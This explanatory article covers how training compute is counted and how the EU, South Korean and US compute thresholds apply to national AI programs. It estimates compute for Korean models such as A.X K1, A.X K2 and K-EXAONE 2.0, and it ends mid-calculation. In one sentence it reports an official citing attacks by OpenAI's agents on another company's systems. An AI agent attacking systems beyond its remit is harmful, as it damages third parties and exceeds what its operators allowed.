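# National AI programs of middle powers and fixed training-compute thresholds

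## Training compute and the legal thresholds

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, lawmakers in Europe, the United States and South Korea have used that number to decide which models are subject to safety rules. If a model exceeds a set amount, its developer may have to assess its risks, publish safety practices or report to a regulator, depending on the jurisdiction. Lawmakers aimed these rules at the largest developers. Middle powers are states other than the United States and China that can fund their own AI models or computing centres. Several have begun to build them, including South Korea, India, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Whether the rules cover their models depends partly on the law and partly on how training compute is counted, which is less exact than a reader might expect from the round numbers in the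 statutes.

In a sovereign AI program, as such efforts are usually called, a government backs the building of AI models, or of the computing capacity to train them, to keep them under national control. For example, in South Korea's action plan for 2026–2028, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the national AI strategy committee sets the goal of making the country one of the world's top three AI powers. The plan's twelve fields of work include an "AI highway" of computing infrastructure and the securing of AI models.

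### Counting the operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication or an addition, on numbers that a computer stores with a movable decimal point. FLOP measures the amount of computation, while FLOPS or FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second. People often confuse these abbreviations. The counts are so large that people write them as powers of ten. The number 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros, and training a model with 10^26 FLOP takes as much computation as training ten models with 10^25 FLOP each.

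Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text behind it can estimate the total. A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the computer first runs forward through the model to get a prediction, at a cost of about two FLOP per parameter: one multiplication and one addition. It then runs backward to work out how each parameter should change. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, because each layer needs two separate calculations, one for its parameters and one for its inputs. Two plus four makes six, which gives the rule of thumb:

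training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps a large database of AI models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the same formula.

Suppose a hypothetical model has 100 billion parameters and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. It is dense, meaning that every token passes through all of the parameters. The formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the 10^25 threshold. Training the same model on 17 trillion tokens would exceed the threshold.

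A token counts each time the model trains on it. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a developer made 164 passes through a dataset of 61 billion tokens, so the number of training tokens in the formula is about 10 trillion.

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the network into blocks called experts. A small routing component sends each token to only a few experts, and the others do no arithmetic for that token. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind the database, therefore counts only the active experts. Developers tend to advertise the total parameter count, and using that number can wrongly place a model above a legal threshold. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for any one token, and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. Counting active parameters gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all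 600 billion would give 5.4 × 10^25, which is fifteen times too high and above the 10^25 threshold.

The alternative is to start from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × sustained speed per chip

Sustained speed is the manufacturer's peak speed multiplied by utilisation, the fraction of the peak that the chips reach. Chips fall well short of the peak because they wait for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI gives a typical utilisation of 30–50% for large training runs. The number of chips multiplied by time is often quoted in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. The Commission applies the method to an unnamed language model with one billion parameters, whose model card reports 370,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Assuming a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, the Commission calculates 6.5 ×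 10^23 FLOP.

The formula's weak point is utilisation, which developers seldom publish. If 5,000 H100s ran for 42 days, the formula gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP at 50% utilisation, the same as for the invented dense model above, but 5.4 × 10^24 at 30%. Epoch AI therefore prefers to count operations from the model's design when it has the details. Counting conventions also differ. Epoch AI counts a multiplication and an addition done in a single fused step as two FLOP, while some authors count them as one and so report half the total. A chip's peak speed also depends on the number format, so an estimate can be wrong if the developer does not name the format.

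The reliability of a compute figure depends on who produced it and from what data. A developer may publish the total itself. If it doesn't, an outside body may estimate the total, or a reader can calculate it from published token counts or GPU-hours with one of the formulas. When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from benchmark scores by comparing the model with others of known compute. Epoch grades its estimates by confidence, and the intervals are wide. For a figure marked "Likely", the 90% confidence interval runs from a tenth of the estimate to ten times the estimate. A model with a "Likely" estimate of 3 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore be above or below 10^25.

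Regulators also have to decide which computation belongs in the total. After the main run, or pre-training, developers carry out post-training, such as fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning. *Recital 111*, part of the EU AI Act's preamble, includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data in the cumulative count. Under the European Commission's guidelines, if a developer generates 100 private synthetic samples and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. If it starts from an existing model's weights, the computation behind those weights counts as well, although a separate test decides whether someone who modifies another company's model takes on that company's duties. The total excludes model evaluations, failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one. Providers (the EU's term for those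 who develop a model, or have it developed, and place it on the market under their own name) may use any method that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30%. If the true figure for the invented model were 30% above its estimated 9 × 10^24 FLOP, it would be 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP.

### The numbers in law

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". This makes it a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, describes the threshold as a way to capture the most advanced models, which at the time came from "a handful of companies".

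The lower European threshold, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the Commission's guidelines rather than the Act. Under the guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose AI if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify, even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the working paper had proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the number after concluding that its examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and non-profits, which it did not think the Act should cover.

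Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* describes a two-part test in South Korea's draft decree: cumulative training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP, and a match with criteria that the science minister publishes. Yoo's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (2025) reports that the ministry said in December 2025 it would finalise the decree largely as drafted. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, lists state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights alongside the compute figure.

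The details were still unsettled in the summer of 2026. In *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), dated 24 August, the software industry's trade association BSA asked the ministry to hold back a draft notice on how companies should carry out the safety duties until work on revising the Act was finished. A separate amendment to the decree was due to take effect on 21 July. The first changes listed in Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) concern vulnerable groups and public procurement, not compute.

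The American threshold of 10^26 operations is older. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed in October of that year, required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than that amount of compute. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and AGORA, an archive of AI laws, lists it as defunct in its entry *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. California's SB 53 still uses the threshold to define a "frontier model", and Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act now covers the same models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. In both states the heaviest duties apply only to developers with large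 revenues; National Law Review gives California's cut-off as more than $500 million a year. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* covers the New York law's history up to its amendment in March 2026.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Jurisdiction | What the number decides | Legal status, early October 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^23 | EU | Sign that a model is a general-purpose AI model | Non-binding guidelines of 18 July 2025 | European Commission |
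| Above 10^25 | EU | Presumption of systemic risk | Binding. Duties apply since 2 August 2025; the Commission can impose fines since 2 August 2026 | European Commission |
| 10^26 | South Korea | Safety duties, if further criteria are met | Act and decree in force since 22 January 2026; fines generally deferred for at least a year | International Trade Administration |
| Above 10^26 | California | Definition of a frontier model | SB 53, signed 29 September 2025 | Orrick |
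| Above 10^26 | New York | Definition of a frontier model | RAISE Act, signed 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* |
| Above 10^26 | United States (federal) | Reporting to the government | Order of 30 October 2023; rescinded, no longer in force | AGORA |

### Why a fixed number takes in more models over time

These thresholds stay fixed until someone changes them, while the price of computation changes. Under the Commission's assumptions for the H100, one GPU-hour delivers about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP, so a run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 5.6 million GPU-hours and a run of 10^26 about 56 million. Suppose a government gives its national laboratory $60 million for chip time and a GPU-hour rents for $2 (both figures are invented). That buys 30 million GPU-hours, or about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European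 threshold but below the South Korean and American ones. If the price falls to $1, the same budget buys about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for the laboratory, or any other developer with $60 million, to cross those thresholds too. The calculation leaves out staff, data and failed runs, but including them would not change the direction of the effect.

Lawmakers have tried a threshold that depends on prices. California State Assembly's *SB 1047*, an analysis of an earlier bill that never became law, describes a definition that required both more than 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. On the assumptions above, a run of just over 10^26 FLOP would have been covered at $2 per GPU-hour, when it costs about $112 million, but not at $1, when it costs about $56 million. New York's legislature included similar compute and cost tests in the first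 version of the RAISE Act, then dropped the cost test when it adopted California's definition.

Without a cost test, the threshold changes only if officials change it. The third paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 51* requires the Commission to amend the EU threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary to reflect the state of the art. Cheaper hardware brings ordinary models over the threshold, while better algorithms let capable ones stay under it. The threshold is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes that month's amendments to the Act. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes.

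## Three views of whether the thresholds reach middle powers

Officials, scholars and commentators hold three views on whether these thresholds reach middle powers, though most were writing about something narrower, such as the Korean statute or India's reliance on American chips. Some think a threshold near the frontier, meaning the largest and most capable models of the day, does not affect latecomers. Others expect cheaper computation to bring national programs under rules written for a few very large developers. A third group thinks the thresholds hardly matter, because shortages of chips and money and dependence on foreign suppliers limit these programs long before regulators do.

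### Thresholds near the frontier spare latecomers

The first argument for this view is that computation costs money roughly in proportion to its amount, so a rule that starts at a very large amount applies only to developers who can pay for it. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) list this among the advantages of the measure, because it lets a regulator concentrate on the best-resourced actors and keep the burden on smaller ones low.

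The view also requires that few developers work at the frontier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for national rules and treaties, assumes that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and that they do so once or twice a year. Finally, the threshold has to stay close to the frontier as the frontier moves. The proposal would raise the threshold over time so that it keeps covering only a small number of systems. If all of these conditions hold, a country several years behind the frontier trains its models well below the threshold and has no obligations to the regulator.

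South Korea's science ministry has described its own threshold in similar terms. When it presented its plans for the decree in September 2025, it said no model, Korean or foreign, met the standard of 10^26 FLOP. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* adds that the number follows an American national security memorandum and is less strict than the European one. The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that in January 2026, shortly before the Act took effect, the government still believed no model anywhere met the criteria, and that only a very limited set of advanced models would ever be subject to the safety duties.

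The ministry's claim is easier to accept for Korean models than for foreign ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites Epoch AI estimates that two publicly available models had already been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by April 2025. The claim could still be true, because the decree also requires a model to meet criteria that the science minister publishes. But in that case those models are excluded only by the criteria, which the minister can change.

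Some critics accept the ministry's description but dislike what follows from it. In an opinion piece on the draft decree, *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, Kyoungsic Min, a privacy counsel at the compliance firm VeraSafe, complains that the ministry delayed the law's consequences with a grace period for fines and then shrank its reach. Min cites the compute threshold as an example, saying that at ten times the European number it ensures that "very few models will ever meet the criteria". (Min mistakenly gives the figure in operations per second instead of total operations.) Min's "ever" goes further than the ministry did, since in September 2025 it expected models of that size to appear soon.

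Companies below the compute threshold are still subject to other parts of the Act, though. *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* (Mok, 2026) cites a survey by the Startup Alliance, an industry group, in which 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups had no system in place for complying. The start-ups complain that the Act's language is vague. Mok adds that a company may have to wait up to 60 days for the ministry to decide whether its product is "high-impact", a category that covers uses such as healthcare and lending and does not depend on compute.

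Analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) take the same view of India. They hold that the country is not yet pushing the frontier, so its more immediate concern is spreading the use of AI and managing the consequences.

### Cheaper computation brings national programs under rules written for giants

A country that cannot afford to train a model above a fixed threshold one year may be able to do so a few years later, as computation gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler, who favour thresholds, write that cheaper computation may bring more of the less well-resourced actors within scope, make the requirements more burdensome and make oversight more costly. They count this as a reason to raise the threshold. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), a paper on the Korean Act from the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, warns that faster chips and better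 algorithms quickly make any compute threshold outdated. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* expects many more models above both 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, but a forecast of model counts does not show how many will come from newcomers.

The argument also holds only if officials leave the threshold unchanged. The Korean Act leaves its threshold to a presidential decree, so the government can raise it without going back to parliament. But it cannot change the EU threshold, which matters to any Korean developer that wants to sell in the EU. The same is true of India, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Middle powers can adjust their own rules, but the first thresholds they meet are likely to be foreign ones.

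The remaining premise is that the duties weigh more on a small developer than on a large one. Developers of any size have to pay to test a model, document its risks and secure its weights, and the same cost takes a larger share of a national laboratory's budget than of a very large company's. The cost varies by jurisdiction.

The complaint so far is about drafting, but the order of events also makes it one about fairness. According to the same estimates from Epoch AI, about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 FLOP by April 2025, four months before the EU's duties for such models began to apply. The companies ahead in 2025 had mostly reached that level without the duties, while later arrivals will have to comply with them as they catch up. This is the ladder-pulling objection, that those who are ahead set rules that hold back those who come after.

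Two Indian researchers, Rohit Saxena and Nidhi Singh of the Foundation for Advancing Science and Technology, make the objection in The New Indian Express' *Kicking down the AI ladder*. They are responding to a call for mandatory third-party testing of frontier models by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic. They write that the companies calling most loudly for restraint built their own systems without it. They argue that testing by bodies the US government authorises would give Washington influence over which systems anyone can deploy. As proof that this power is real, they cite Anthropic cutting off users outside the United States from its model Fable 5 after an American export-control directive.

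Their historical parallel is the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but entrenched the position of the states that already had them. India rejected what the politician Jaswant Singh called "nuclear apartheid", went without foreign technology for decades, built the capability anyway, and in 2008 won a waiver from the group of countries that controls nuclear exports. Saxena and Singh want India to become a supplier that others cannot do without, and so earn a say in global AI rules rather than refuse them.

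Neither of them mentions a compute threshold, and the nuclear parallel fits thresholds poorly. The treaty divides states into those that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not, whereas a threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to both Anthropic's next model and an Indian laboratory's first large one. The objection still applies to the head start, the unequal weight of the duties, and the question of who picked the number. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* comes closer to what Saxena and Singh fear. Its threshold would rise and so spare small programs, but the paper suggests that access to the latest AI chips could depend on joining the scheme. Even a country with no frontier model would then have to accept the rules to keep its supply of chips.

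Hindustan Times' *The true meaning of sovereign AI power* argues that common safety standards are necessary but warns that a few leading states could write them, then make other countries meet them before selling in those states or buying advanced systems. It also questions the nuclear analogy because inspectors can count nuclear material and watch missile silos, whereas people can copy or hide a model.

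Indian officials speak in similar terms. After the United States and China agreed in late September to hold a dialogue on AI, Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the government's IndiaAI Mission, said on 7 October 2026 that the two countries should not write safety regulations alone and that the rules should come out of a consultation that includes India. Ayush (2026) reports in *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* that in the same speech he pointed to recent attacks by OpenAI's agents on another company's systems and said there was a dire need for proper guardrails. In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, the columnist Mithun MK (2026) goes further and asks governments to agree on capability thresholds that would trigger extra tests or a temporary halt, provided that American and Chinese companies cannot use a pause to protect their lead.

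Cai and Guan (2026), of Fudan University in Shanghai, describe the mechanism more generally in *The Differentiated Global South*. They list four imbalances that developing countries face. One is "regulatory spillover", in which rules made elsewhere put pressure on a country to adapt its own institutions. The others are concentrated infrastructure, concentrated capital and models, and weak influence in international bodies.

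The Indian critics mostly ask for a part in writing the rules, which a higher threshold alone would not give them. Their argument connects to compute thresholds when combined with Heim and Koessler's point about falling prices.

### Chips, money and suppliers are the nearer limits

Some people doubt that the thresholds matter much either way. A national program needs chips, money to pay for them and people who can use them before it can train a model of any size, and lacking any one of these may stop it before it reaches a threshold.

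Middle powers depend on foreign chips. Joshi (2026) notes in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* that the IndiaAI Mission had 38,000 chips in early 2026, all from American suppliers. Money alone does not remove this dependence. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly spent $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024. In 2023, the Biden administration placed the country under export restrictions because of its ties to Chinese technology firms, and it responded by cutting back on Chinese technology and relying more on Washington. Joshi concludes that full AI sovereignty is out of reach for even the most capable middle powers and recommends "managed interdependence", which means building some capacity at home and spreading the remaining dependence across several partners. According to an estimate by the UN's scientific panel on AI, cited by Hindustan Times, 75% of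 the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers is in the United States and 15% is in China, leaving 10% for all other countries.

Most middle powers cannot spend as much on AI as the United Arab Emirates. Chatham House, the London think tank, estimates that the EU's €20 billion plan for AI computing is about 5% of the size of Stargate, an American data-centre project announced at $500 billion. Private investment in AI in 2024 was $109.1 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom.

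These governments also may not want to train frontier models. In *Datacenter Delusions*, Leicht lists reasons a middle power might want computing capacity: to run specialised AI systems at home, to run all of the country's AI at home, to train specialised models, or to train frontier models. He says that every attempt to catch up with the frontier has failed despite the money spent, except perhaps that of Elon Musk's company xAI, and that middle powers show little sign of having a plan for the talent they would need.

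However, Leicht's evidence does not show that chips are the obstacle. He describes plans for roughly 100,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents per project within 18 to 24 months. Under the European Commission's assumptions about that chip, even 100,000 would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in less than a month if a government gave them all to one run. His argument therefore rests on talent and intent, and governments can change their intentions. He also makes an exception for the Emirates, and possibly Saudi Arabia, which could become exporters of computing capacity. Exporting capacity would not bring them under the thresholds, because the duties apply to a model's developer, not the data center's owner.

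Dependence on foreign models can also push a government towards larger models of its own. Ha Jung-woo, the new vice chairman of South Korea's national AI strategy committee, warned on 31 August 2026 that American export controls on the best models could return at any time, citing Washington's June control on Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, Ha concluded that Korea must keep building its own AI and wants a review of whether the national foundation model project can narrow the gap with frontier models. A program that tries to narrow that gap will need more computation, which moves it closer to the thresholds.

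The Global Center on AI Governance's *What can we learn from India's infrastructure-led approach to AI governance* draws a different lesson from dependence, arguing that the focus on regulation is misplaced because who can build AI is decided earlier, by access to computing power, data and digital systems.

The last premise concerns models whose training compute stays below the threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists better data, model optimisation and new architectures as ways to raise capability without more computation. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) adds that the computation needed for a given level of performance tends to drop significantly over a short time, and criticises the thresholds for encouraging the belief that only huge training runs produce frontier capabilities. A laboratory can also use distillation, which trains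 a small model on the outputs of a large one. Because the European count excludes the large model's own training, a national laboratory that distilled a foreign system could stay far below 10^25 FLOP. Further training a foreign model's downloaded weights does not avoid the threshold in this way.

Many programs choose small models for reasons other than getting around the rules. India's Sarvam, a government-supported project, builds models for the country's 22 national languages and for uses such as medical advice over WhatsApp. Although Saxena and Singh worry about the ladder, they recommend small language models for farming, healthcare and public administration. If India took their advice, its models could stay below the thresholds for a long time.

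### The four disputed questions

The disagreement comes down to four questions.

1. How much computation have the national models used? The Korean ministry's statement concerned 10^26 FLOP and says nothing about the European threshold, which is ten times lower. Few developers publish the number.

2. How soon will the programs cross? Falling prices bring the date forward, and scarce chips, thin budgets and a preference for small models push it back. Those who make the ladder-pulling objection need the prices to win within a few years.

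3. How heavy are the duties? Min calls South Korea's maximum fine of 30 million won, about $22,500, nominal. If the duties elsewhere are equally light, crossing a threshold costs a latecomer little and the objection loses most of its force.

4. Should the thresholds rise? The claim that they spare latecomers depends on it in the long run. Heim and Koessler see reasons to move them in either direction, and ITIF would drop compute from the Korean Act altogether and have the country's AI safety institute test models after their release.

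## South Korea: how much computation its national models have used

Training each of South Korea's national models took roughly 1 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about 10–30% of the European threshold for systemic risk and 1–3% of South Korea's own threshold. Only one of these figures comes from a developer, and it is a planned budget rather than a measured total. The others are calculated from the parameter and token counts that developers publish, except that the token count for the largest model is assumed.

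### The competition

The models come from the Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project, a contest that the government launched in June 2025. Korea JoongAng Daily describes the contest's goal as building models with about 95 percent of the performance of the world's best. The science ministry eliminates teams in successive rounds, and the remaining teams get to use government-owned chips.

The national AI model project began with five teams, each a consortium led by one company. In January 2026 the ministry dropped the teams led by Naver Cloud and NC AI, then held an extra selection that added a start-up, Motif Technologies. On 18 August it dropped Motif as well (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI model project*), leaving the mobile operator SK Telecom, the LG group's AI laboratory and the start-up Upstage. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun, the ministry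 will choose the final two early in 2027.

### SK Telecom's budget for A.X K1

SK Telecom built its first model for the project, A.X K1, in about four months. In *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) its engineers explain that they worked out how much computation they could afford and then chose the model's size to fit. They expected to have 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips for about 75 days. They also assumed that each chip would sustain 3.84 × 10^14 FLOP per second, based on the efficiency of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek:

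1,024 chips × 75 days × 86,400 seconds × 3.84 × 10^14 FLOP per second ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a quarter of the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a fortieth of South Korea's 10^26. The assumed speed is reasonable because it is about 39% of the H200's peak, within Epoch AI's typical range of 30–50%. The peak figure is the one the European Commission uses for the H100, which has the same peak speed as the H200.

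In tests on a cluster of 64 servers, each chip at first performed only 95 trillion FLOP per second, a quarter of the assumed speed, because the network in SK Telecom's rented data centre slowed traffic between chips. The engineers changed how they split the model across chips, which raised the speed to 261 trillion, and two further changes raised it to 302 trillion, still about a fifth below the assumption. To keep the planned total, the company increased the number of chips from 1,024 to 1,536 after several days, and pre-training took about 73 days. If all 1,536 chips had run at the best measured speed for the whole period, they would have performed 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The true figure must be lower because the run began with fewer chips.

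The other method from the first section starts from the model's design. A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active for each token, and SK Telecom trained it on about 10 trillion tokens:

6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP

The result is about a fifth below the company's budget. Restarts and adjustments, which use chip-hours without training on more tokens, probably account for part of the difference. The gap doesn't matter for the legal question, because even on the highest of the three figures, A.X K1 would have needed more than three times as much computation to reach 10^25.

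### The four models of 2026

The four teams in the second round submitted new models in the summer of 2026. All four models use a mixture-of-experts design, so the calculation of their training compute depends on active parameters.

SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, a third more than A.X K1, but the same 33 billion active ones. The extra parameters are in additional experts, 256 instead of 192, and the model still sends each token to only eight of them. In *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the company reports pre-training the model on about 8.2 trillion tokens, using 512 Nvidia B200 chips for roughly 70 days. The formula gives 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1.7 × 10^24 including the company's count of post-training tokens. A.X K2 therefore took about a fifth less computation than A.X K1. Mistakenly counting all 688 billion parameters, rather than only the active ones, would give 3.4 ×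 10^25 FLOP.

Upstage's Solar Open 2 has 250 billion parameters, of which 15 billion are active for each token. According to *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), Upstage trained it on 10 trillion tokens, then again on the best 1 trillion of those, and finally on another 0.865 trillion so that it could handle longer texts. That works out to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

Upstage copied 5.69 billion parameters, about 2.3% of the new model, from its predecessor, Solar Open 1. The Commission's rule that the computation behind existing weights counts is hard to apply to such a small share of a model. The strictest reading would add the predecessor's entire training. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) gives a target of 20 trillion tokens for that model, which has 12 billion active parameters. If Upstage met the target, the earlier run took about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP and the combined total is 2.5 × 10^24,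 about the same as SK Telecom's budget for A.X K1.

Motif 3 has 314 billion parameters, of which only 13.2 billion are active. Motif Technologies reports in *Motif 3* (2026) that it pre-trained the model on about 12.5 trillion tokens, more than either SK Telecom or Upstage used. Because so few parameters are active, its total training computation is still the smallest of the three, at 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

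On 31 July LG AI Research released K-EXAONE 2.0, which has 750 billion parameters and which it calls the largest foundation model developed in Korea. Its training compute is the hardest to estimate because the model card, *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B*, lists 37 billion active parameters but not the number of training tokens. If LG used between 8.2 and 12.5 trillion tokens, as the other three teams did, the formula gives 1.8 to 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would have taken about 45 trillion tokens, more than three and a half times Motif's total.

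LG also built on an earlier model, the first K-EXAONE, which has 236 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. It added layers, widened the existing ones and continued training, a process it calls "upcycling". The European count would therefore include the first model's computation. The argument for including all of it is stronger than for Solar Open 2, because LG expanded the whole model instead of copying a small part. Assuming the same range of token counts, the first model adds 1.1 to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of 2.9 to 4.5 × 10^24. The upper end of that range is the highest plausible figure for any of these models, and it is less than half the European threshold.

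| Model | Parameters, total / active (billions) | Pre-training tokens (trillions) | Training compute (FLOP) | Origin of the compute figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K1 | 519 / 33 | about 10 | 2.5 × 10^24 | SK Telecom's planned budget |
| A.X K1 | 519 / 33 | about 10 | 2.0 × 10^24 | Calculated from active parameters and tokens |
| A.X K2 | 688 / 33 | 8.2 | 1.6 × 10^24 | Calculated from active parameters and tokens |
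| Solar Open 2 | 250 / 15 | 11.9 | 1.1 × 10^24 | Calculated from active parameters and tokens, without Solar Open 1 |
| Motif 3 | 314 / 13.2 | 12.5 | 9.9 × 10^23 | Calculated from active parameters and tokens |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | 750 / 37 | not on the model card | 1.8–2.8 × 10^24 | Calculated, assuming 8.2–12.5 trillion tokens and leaving out the first K-EXAONE |

The calculated figures leave out post-training. That makes little difference for A.X K2, but it may matter more for Solar Open 2 and Motif 3. Upstage trained twelve specialist versions of its model and Motif trained seven, and each company then trained a single model to imitate all of its specialists. The Commission's exclusion for parent models may not apply, because the specialists are the same size as the model trained to imitate them. In any case, Motif's post-training would have to use nine times as much computation as its pre-training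 to bring the model to 10^25, which seems very unlikely.

All the models used far more computation than the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, but none came near the upper one. The pre-training computation of all four second-round models adds up to about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still below the upper threshold.

SK Telecom had about 16.2 trillion candidate tokens for A.X K2 and used half, because the full pool far exceeded the project's computing budget and schedule. Upstage cut a pool of 20 trillion tokens to 10 trillion, also under a fixed budget. This fits the view that, at least so far, a lack of chips limits national programs long before regulation does. Both companies then looked for ways to get more out of each operation. In a test on a small model, Upstage's new architecture needed 210 billion tokens to reach the same score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, that the old architecture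 reached with 671 billion. *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"* (안 and 서, 2026) reports that A.X K2 scored 32.2 percentage points higher than A.X K1 on average across 14 benchmarks. A.X K2 also took less computation.

Lim Woo-hyung, co-head of LG AI Research, told 안 and 서 that a much larger model was an unavoidable strategic choice, because small models alone would not close the gap with the big foreign companies. He conceded that the improvement since the first round might look gradual. According to its model card, LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 solves 68.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, compared with 49.4% for its predecessor, but its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 83.8 to 83.5.

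### The August selection

The ministry scored the four teams out of 100, with 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for the judgement of ten experts and 25 for the opinions of users. The teams averaged 22.5, 28.8 and 17.6 on these parts, respectively. The gaps between first and last place were small, from 2.4 points among the experts to 5 points among users, and a different team came first in each category.

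The scores also give some idea of how far the models are from the frontier. The ministry relies on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. All four models scored at least 31, and Motif 3 scored highest with 47. The ministry said this ranked it tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, had 63. In January the best Korean model had 32 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had 51, so the gap shrank from 19 points to 16, according to 이 of the news agency Newspim. If the goal of 95 percent applied to this index, a Korean model would have needed about 60 points in August. Motif 3 had 75 percent of the leading model's score, and the three surviving teams' models had less.

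The ministry nonetheless eliminated Motif. Ryu Je-myung, the second vice science minister, praised its technology but said it did somewhat worse than the others on usability, which made up much of the score. Motif 3 used the least computation of the three models whose totals can be calculated. One index and a handful of models can't establish a rule, but among these national models more FLOP did not mean a higher score. A FLOP threshold would treat A.X K2 as more worrying than Motif 3, even though Motif 3 scored higher on the ministry's chosen measure.

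In August, Ryu said, based on the index, that the gap between Korean models and the best in the world had narrowed. At a later briefing, which Korea JoongAng Daily covered, he said that the gap had widened since Anthropic's Mythos model arrived in April, as part of his case for a much larger program.

### What a team could train with 1,000 chips

The state's support grows with each stage. In the first half of 2026 it was about 768 B200 chips. For the second half, each of the three remaining teams gets about 1,000, and Kyunghyang Shinmun values the support at 120 billion won in total.

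Estimating what 1,000 chips could do requires a realistic speed for a B200. SK Telecom's run for A.X K2 used 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP on 512 chips over 70 days, or about 5.2 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip. Upstage's plan for Solar Open 1 was more cautious. Training a model with about 10 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens in three months with 480 chips works out to 3.2 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip.

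Suppose that a team used all 1,000 chips for one uninterrupted run of 180 days:

1,000 chips × 180 days × 86,400 seconds × 5.2 × 10^14 FLOP per second ≈ 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP

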